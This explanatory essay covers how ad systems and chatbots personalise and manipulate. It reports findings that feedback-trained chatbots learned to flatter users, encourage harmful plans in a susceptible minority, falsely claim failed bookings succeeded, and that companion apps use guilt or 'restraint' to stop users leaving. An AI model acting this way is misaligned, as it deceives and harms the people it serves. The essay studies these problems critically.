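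Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not assigned viewers at random. An advertising system is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people within it. Suppose only frequent make-up buyers ever purchase, and the wording doesn't affect them. If 15% of the women who see the lively advertisement are frequent buyers, compared with 10% of those who see the quiet one, the lively advertisement will produce 50% more purchases per viewer without being more persuasive.

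In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that this can threaten field studies in general, but consider it highly unlikely to explain their results. Delivery alone could explain the cosmetics campaign only if Facebook had found keener buyers for the lively advertisement among extraverts and for the quiet one among introverts. That would be a strange coincidence in most experiments, but it is less strange here because Facebook's system is designed to find the right viewers for each advertisement.

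The problem extends beyond one study. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns that the comparison tests platforms offer advertisers still do not support the same conclusions as randomised experiments. They remain useful for predicting which advertisement will do better on the same platform with the same settings. That may be enough for a shop that only wants sales, but finding out whether personality matching makes a message more persuasive requires separating the effect of the wording from the effect of who saw it.

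These campaigns measured behaviour (small purchases and free or cheap apps) but not belief. Research on political advertisements has come somewhat closer to measuring it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* builds on an earlier finding that people judge political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements match their personality, and reports that warnings did not remove this advantage. But people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing how they vote.

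### Cambridge Analytica and the 2016 election

Personality targeting became notorious in 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected the data, but Facebook's rules at the time let the app take information about its users' friends. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted of its psychological profiles.

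The misuse of data is well established, but the effect on the election is not. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of voters who did and did not receive the firm's messages. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the firm and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff had doubted their accuracy. The experiments by Matz and colleagues show at most that a related technique can sell cosmetics. Their paper mentions press reports that a 2016 campaign had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, but says it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

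There is better evidence about other targeted advertisements in the same election. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recruited about 13,500 Americans who let software record the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the vote. The researchers identified almost 60,000 advertisements that discouraged voting, for instance by urging a boycott or giving false instructions. Some came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation that had used Facebook interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." to reach Black Americans. Non-White people in the most closely contested states saw especially many of these advertisements, most of all in areas where minorities were the majority.

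The researchers then looked up who had voted. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including income, party and voting history. Turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.8% among those who had not. The estimated gap was about 17 percentage points among non-White voters in minority counties of contested states, but estimates for such narrow groups are imprecise.

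Even the average effect is uncertain, because the advertisements were not randomly assigned and an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain the gap. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared exposed people only with those who had seen other political advertisements, or only with those who had seen none. They equate the average effect with about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is close to 1.9% of all American adults, so they seem to have assumed that every adult saw the advertisements.

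Kim and colleagues cite experiments on issue campaigns in which microtargeting made messages 70% more effective at changing attitudes. Political messages usually change attitudes very little, so the effect may still be small after a 70% increase. Researchers have much better evidence on who saw the 2016 advertisements than on how those advertisements affected turnout, and they have no reliable estimate of Cambridge Analytica's contribution.

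### More scams for people who click on scams

An advertising system can exploit a weakness even if no one designed it to find one. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents and wrote that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to users' interests. The article is among the winning work in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

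If a retired man clicks on a fake investment offer that uses a celebrity's face, the platform's system counts the click as a sign of interest, just as it would a click on garden furniture, and shows him similar offers. The people who are easiest for scammers to attract therefore get the most opportunities to lose money, even though nobody has labelled them as gullible.

Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. A separate document put annual revenue from these advertisements at about $7 billion. The better-known estimate of $16 billion, or 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, also covers advertisements for illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods.

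Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected scammers below that threshold more for ads. If the system correctly rated 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, about 90 of them would be scammers, and all 100 could keep advertising at a higher price. Meta said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

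Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to provide a corrected figure. Meta said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Even if these figures are all accurate, billions of scam advertisements could still be in circulation.

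A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, suggests that exposure depended partly on how hard Meta tried to reduce it. Advertisements for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content made up about 19% of Meta's revenue from China in 2024. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure.

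The documents are good evidence that personalisation increased exposure among people who had already clicked, but they do not show how many of those people lost money because of the additional advertisements. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States, but that estimate includes scams that did not use advertising. For example, one Canadian victim in the November report lost C$40,000 after a scammer hijacked a friend's Facebook account, a fraud that needed no advertisement.

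### Interfaces that make it hard to refuse

Some companies obstruct choices that users have already made, using tricks that designers call "dark patterns". A service may let people join with one click but make them go through a series of pages to leave, or it may show a bright "accept" button and hide the refusal under "other options". These designs make it harder for people to stop or say no once they have decided to, whereas endless scrolling tempts them to continue.

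The largest platforms also used the practice. In early 2022 France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites, including YouTube, let users accept tracking cookies with one click but required several steps to refuse them. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US accusations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling needlessly difficult. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and the case concerned a shopping subscription rather than a feed.

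Regulators' cases show that companies used these designs, but an experiment can measure how well they work. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value and randomly varied how hard it was to decline. About 11% accepted when they could simply say yes or no. With mild obstacles, such as a recommended "accept" button and a less direct way to refuse, 26% accepted. With more aggressive obstacles, including extra screens that people could not skip immediately, 42% did.

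The mild version worked especially well on people with less education, and it caused little of the anger that the aggressive version provoked. A company that wants to keep its customers would therefore have reason to prefer it. Because the experiment assigned screens at random, it provides stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than the personality-matched advertisements do. Neither version required personal data, since everyone in a group faced the same obstacles.

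## How does a personalised chatbot learn to please its user?

Meta's advertising system showed more scams to people who had clicked on scams because it counted every click as a sign of interest. Chatbot developers often train their models on people's ratings of replies instead. A rating is usually better evidence of quality than a click. But people also give high ratings to replies that flatter them, hide a mistake or encourage something they will regret, and training on ratings makes those replies more likely too.

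### From ratings to behaviour

A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good replies. It then has the model write replies to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

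People cannot score that many replies by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. In the standard method, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each reply a score that fits this rule:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%. After learning from many such choices, the reward model can score replies that nobody has rated.

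Developers can also train a chatbot on reactions from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction. The developers compared three versions of a chatbot in a live test, each on at least a million prompts. The more weight predicted Love reactions had in training, the more Love reactions users left. But the version with the highest weight began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often leave a Love reaction after a friendly goodbye. A system optimised for viewing time would be unlikely to end conversations early, so training on approval can go wrong in different ways from training on attention.

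Users can approve of replies that don't benefit them. Some people like to hear that they are right. People also rate a reply before they know its consequences. For example, a student may be delighted with a chatbot that writes an essay for them, and later fail the exam. And users can't see everything a chatbot has done, so they may reward it for a task it only claims to have finished.

### How strongly people reward agreement

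If raters generally preferred flattery, that alone could explain why chatbots flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested for this preference in three collections of human choices between replies. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
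|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters weakly prefer agreeable replies, often where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has stated a correct fact. But when users made an unsound moral or personal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The result depends on who rates the replies and what the developers ask them to judge.

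Training can amplify a weak preference. Excluding ties, the raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, a difference of about 0.35 points under the formula above. A chatbot that imitated the raters would give the agreeable reply at the same rate, but one trained only to maximise its score would give it every time if the replies were otherwise equal. In practice, the pressure is weaker because developers combine several signals and limit how far training can change the model.

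Developers also use language models instead of human raters to judge replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that were likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the values were emphasised and 36.9% when they were suppressed. Emphasising 20 randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can produce flattery, but it did not measure how often this happens in commercial products.

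### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

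The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can reply candidly or flatter them. Suppose also that the primary signal alone originally determined each reply's score, but the new version gives that signal 60% of the weight and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings 40%.

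| Reply | Primary signal | Predicted thumbs | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.80** | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **0.72** |

The primary signal still favours the candid reply, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new model generally did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company launched it because users had responded positively. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing the signal's flaws.

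OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over behavioural concerns even if users liked the model. Its explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

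### Flattering only the people who fall for it

People noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because the new behaviour was so widespread. A fault that affected one user in fifty would be much harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce such a fault.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

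| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question that revealed their opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

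The chatbot learned the bad behaviour within a few rounds in this first experiment, where every simulated user rewarded it. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would mark down a chatbot that told them to relapse. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible and other users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

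Personalisation lets a chatbot get good ratings from users who want different things. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 reward sound advice and two reward encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone the same does best by giving sound advice, which gets 98 good ratings. One that can tell the groups apart can get all 100 by encouraging the other two. As with Meta's scam advertisements, nobody has to label the vulnerable users for the chatbot to learn this.

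The chatbot could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with some background about the user. This background implied that susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The researchers report that targeting still emerged when they left out the description of gullibility. A real chatbot might pick up similar cues from a user's messages or from stored memories.

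The model trained with 2% susceptible users had the same average scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training, so the scores did not reveal the problem. Repeating a test won't help if it contains none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. A random sample of real conversations could include some harmful ones, but only about one in fifty conversations in the sample would come from the targeted group.

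The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop it, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they improved the model's benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

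The main limitation is that the researchers decided how their simulated users would respond. The study shows that training can find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists and rewards the wrong replies, but not how many real people would reward them. Williams and colleagues argue that a very small group is enough for this to happen, and that an experiment with real users in these situations would be costly and could be unethical. They got similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, though those are still small by current standards. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to convince real raters that wrong answers were right. That study supports the idea that approval can reward deception, but not the finding that models learn to target susceptible users.

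### What memory adds

Memory could make a chatbot more sycophantic even without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

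Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile extracted from that history. The table shows how often replies did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
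| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Memory profiles greatly increased sycophancy in three models and had no detectable effect in two. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction, rather than the facts about the user, may have caused some of the increase. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers built their own simple memory system because they could not test the commercial ones directly.

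They found a different pattern when models explained political issues. A chatbot can excuse a user's behaviour without knowing much about the user, but it has to know the user's politics to echo them. Having a student's history brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

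Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a user's own profile from the effect of other context. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing that user's one-paragraph profile just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a different user's profile made little difference. Long personal conversations increased it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they were another user's. Length alone does not explain this increase, because a long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points.

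This suggests that personal talk makes models somewhat more agreeable, and that information about the actual user has a larger effect. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Its effect also varied between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The way users expressed themselves had a larger effect than a profile did on average. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with those who seemed open to it. All the users were fictional, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

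### How memory loses the correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason a short profile can be worse than the whole conversation. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, tested the commercial memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In simulated conversations, a user expressed a misconception or a dubious moral principle to an assistant. The assistant later answered a related question with access to either the full conversation or only what the memory system had saved.

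They counted how often an answer that had been correct without context switched to the one the user's mistake implied. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions had only two answers, which made wrong answers more likely, so the columns are not directly comparable. But the rise within each column suggests that the memory systems caused it. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that colds are viral. A system that saves mainly the user's statements may store the mistaken belief without the correction, so the next day the model receives only the belief.

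Further tests supported this explanation. When the simulated assistant pushed back on a dubious moral principle instead of supporting it, Zep's sycophancy rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, apparently because its memories retained some of the assistant's side. Mem0's rate hardly changed unless the user accepted the correction, in which case it fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right and the model wrong, however, memories of the conversation often led the model to the correct answer.

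The researchers tried three fixes on Mem0, and compared sycophancy on the moral dilemmas with accuracy on a separate test of recall.

| Version | Sycophancy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included in what Mem0 processes | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of extracted memories | 12.8% | 75.7% |

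The two fixes that preserved the assistant's side of the conversation worked best, and neither made the model worse at remembering. They show that a system can remember a user without becoming this sycophantic. However, the second fix often recorded the assistant's correction as if the user had said it, and the summaries had no way to resolve contradictions that build up over months.

Other attempts have gone less well. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of filtering or compressing memories after retrieval, which only partly solved the problem and often made useful personalisation worse. The models paid more than twice as much attention to retrieved memories as to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 56.1% to 40.2% when a false belief was added to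 its memory.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for memory-related sycophancy and found a median failure rate of 97%. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, so the result shows that nearly all the models have this weakness, not that 97% of ordinary replies are sycophantic.

All these studies measured chatbots' replies, not their effects on users. Memory can clearly make some chatbots more sycophantic, but the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues found that memory had at most small effects on users.

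### What flattering advice does to people

The evidence on the effects of sycophancy itself is better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy was in 11 models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

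The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, but the live conversations are closer to real use.

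Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This result was exploratory, but writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

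People nevertheless rated the flattering advice 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They did not seem to recognise the flattery. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called the deception "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship, without telling the user they were right.

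Neither making the reply neutral and machine-like instead of warm nor telling people that it came from an AI reduced its effect on their judgement or willingness to make amends. They trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. To reduce that influence, developers would therefore have to change what the advice says.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident, although being less willing to repair the relationship could still do harm.

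The comparison with human advice is also debatable. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned it and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' signals. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. This weakens the claim that models flatter 49% more than people, but not the results of the experiments, which assigned replies at random.

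The paper's evidence does not establish the "dependence" in its title. Participants said after a single session that they would be willing to return, but this doesn't show that they would find it hard to stop. Over longer periods, people can grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. The chatbots in the study had these effects using only what people told them in the conversation, without a memory or profile. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings or willingness to return would have picked the flattering one, much as OpenAI's A/B test favoured an update that the company soon withdrew.

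## Do AI companies gain from holding attention as platforms do?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o even though users had liked it in tests. How companies earn money partly determines whether they can usually afford to do that. A social media feed earns more the longer people scroll, because it can show them more advertisements and showing another existing post costs very little. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). A chatbot has to compute each new reply, so an extra hour of use always costs the company money and only sometimes brings in revenue.

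### What an extra hour is worth

| How the company earns | What an extra hour brings | What the company has reason to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising in a feed | Revenue, at little cost | Time |
| Flat subscription | Cost | Renewal |
| Charge per use | Revenue | More use, if the customer accepts the bill |
| Advertising in a chatbot | Revenue, if the ads earn more than the replies cost | Conversations about things to buy |
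| Fee on purchases | Cost, unless the user buys something | Purchases |
| Companion app | Depends on its mix of subscriptions, extras and ads | Attachment |

*ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing. Longer conversations cost more to run, so a company that charges a flat fee has a reason to want short ones, but it also wants customers to renew.

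Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of chat costs the company 10 cents. The company keeps $17 a month from someone who chats for 30 hours and $14 from someone who chats for 60. If the lighter user cancels after eight months and the heavier one after twelve, it keeps $136 from the first and $168 from the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can lose money on each additional hour and still profit from a habit that keeps people subscribed for longer.

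The customers who pay per use are mainly businesses and programmers who build a model into their own software. AI companies earn more when these customers use the model more, but the customers can see what each task costs and can switch to a cheaper model if the replies are longer than they need.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" and said it set a company's incentives against its users' (Tubefilter, 2026). OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October the ads had reached 83 countries, and the company had more than 100,000 advertisers (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

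ChatGPT's advertising business is growing fast but is still small for a service its size. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The second figure projects a shopping spike over a whole year. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so $2 billion comes to less than $2 a year per user. The average is higher for people who see advertisements.

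Adults on ChatGPT's Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, may see a labelled advertisement below a reply, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The system chooses it based on the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation switched on, past chats and memory. Personalised advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI says that advertisers never see conversations, and that a separate system handles advertisements so that they cannot influence replies.

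Free users can also turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages a day. When they reach the limit, ChatGPT may offer more access if they turn advertisements back on. Extra messages from free users cost OpenAI money, so it rations them when there is no advertising, but advertising revenue can cover that cost.

Whether AI companies gain from holding attention depends on how often people click on advertisements. OpenAI suggests an initial maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click for advertisers who set their own bids, in the advertisers' version of *Ads in ChatGPT*. If a click brings in $3 and one advertisement in 300 gets a click, each advertisement earns a cent on average, so a reply that carries one makes a profit if it costs less than a cent to produce.

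Some chatbot conversations earn more advertising money than others. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and its advertising policy also covers personal vulnerability, including grief, loneliness and relationship distress. If the company applies these rules well, an hour spent talking about a divorce earns no advertising money. It could still earn money indirectly, because someone who comes to ChatGPT for comfort may also start asking it about holidays and kitchen equipment.

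OpenAI's advertising system also learns from how people respond to ads. Meta's system did too, and as a result, people who clicked on scam ads were shown more of them. OpenAI says it is selective about advertisers and is building protections against scams.

More seriously, advertising could affect the chatbot itself. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if a company trained it to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it does not let advertising affect answers, and nobody has shown otherwise. The criticism is about what the company might be tempted to do as it comes to rely on the money.

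### How Meta uses conversations

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use conversations with Meta AI to help choose the advertisements, posts and videos that people see on its platforms. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users cannot opt out, although they can adjust what they see.

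Meta says it does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose which advertisements to show. It does not name debt, grief or loneliness, and the promise does not cover recommended posts. A user who tells Meta AI about a debt they have hidden from their spouse might therefore see more about borrowing on Instagram.

Conversations with Meta AI can earn the company money even if no advertisement appears in the chat, because they give it better information for selling advertisements elsewhere. An expert interviewed by Roytburg (2025) predicted from this incentive that the next step would be to design bots that keep people talking, but did not report that Meta had done so.

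Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September 2026, and says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems (Meta, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that Meta could revoke this policy. Meta also plans a version that encrypts conversations with a key only the user holds, which would make the promise harder to break.

*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that heavy users of Muse can pay $20 or $100 a month, but that Meta expects most use to be free and hopes to profit from a small fee on transactions. A long conversation that ends without a purchase would then only cost Meta money, so Meta would be tempted to encourage spending rather than long conversations. Muse can make suggestions unprompted and pay for things, though Meta says Muse checks with the user before buying.

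### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies that make companion apps sell the relationship itself, through subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that many of these apps claim sessions as long as those of video games but lose a large share of their users over time. The companies therefore have a strong reason to intervene when someone is about to leave. Users often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, whereas the operator of a feed has to guess. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations.

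The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges it said it was leaving, and they classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and found six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user will miss, which the researchers call FOMO, for "fear of missing out";
- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot;
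- pressing the user to answer a question;
- ignoring the goodbye;
- writing as if the user could not leave without permission, for example by describing the character grabbing their arm.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. None appeared in the replies of Flourish, the well-being app, which was also the only one of the six that sold no paid extras. Advertising doesn't explain the differences among the other five well, since Replika carried no advertisements but had more than twice the rate of Chai, which did carry them.

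To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

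| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Hurting the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| FOMO | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

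The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The paper's best-known figure is an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent. They sent an average of 3.6 after the FOMO line, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell. They also stayed about six times as long.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the FOMO line, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five lines. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many people were just being polite. One participant, for example, responded to the restraint line by suggesting a time to talk later. In another experiment, the FOMO line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not require much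 of a relationship.

Lines about restraint or hurting the chatbot made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think that the company deserved to be sued. The FOMO line had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that tracked complaints and cancellations would therefore learn to drop those lines and keep the FOMO line, which also held people longest.

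These tactics fit the definition of manipulation used here, but the experiments do not show dependence. Participants were new to the chatbot, said goodbye because they were told to, and had only one session. The direct effect on total use is also small. If 12 to 23% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, then 4 to 9% of conversations contain one of these tactics. The tactics kept people about 40 seconds longer than a plain farewell, weighted by how often the apps used each one. That adds less than four seconds to the average conversation. This rough calculation mixes different groups of users and leaves out any effect on whether people come back, which could matter much more.

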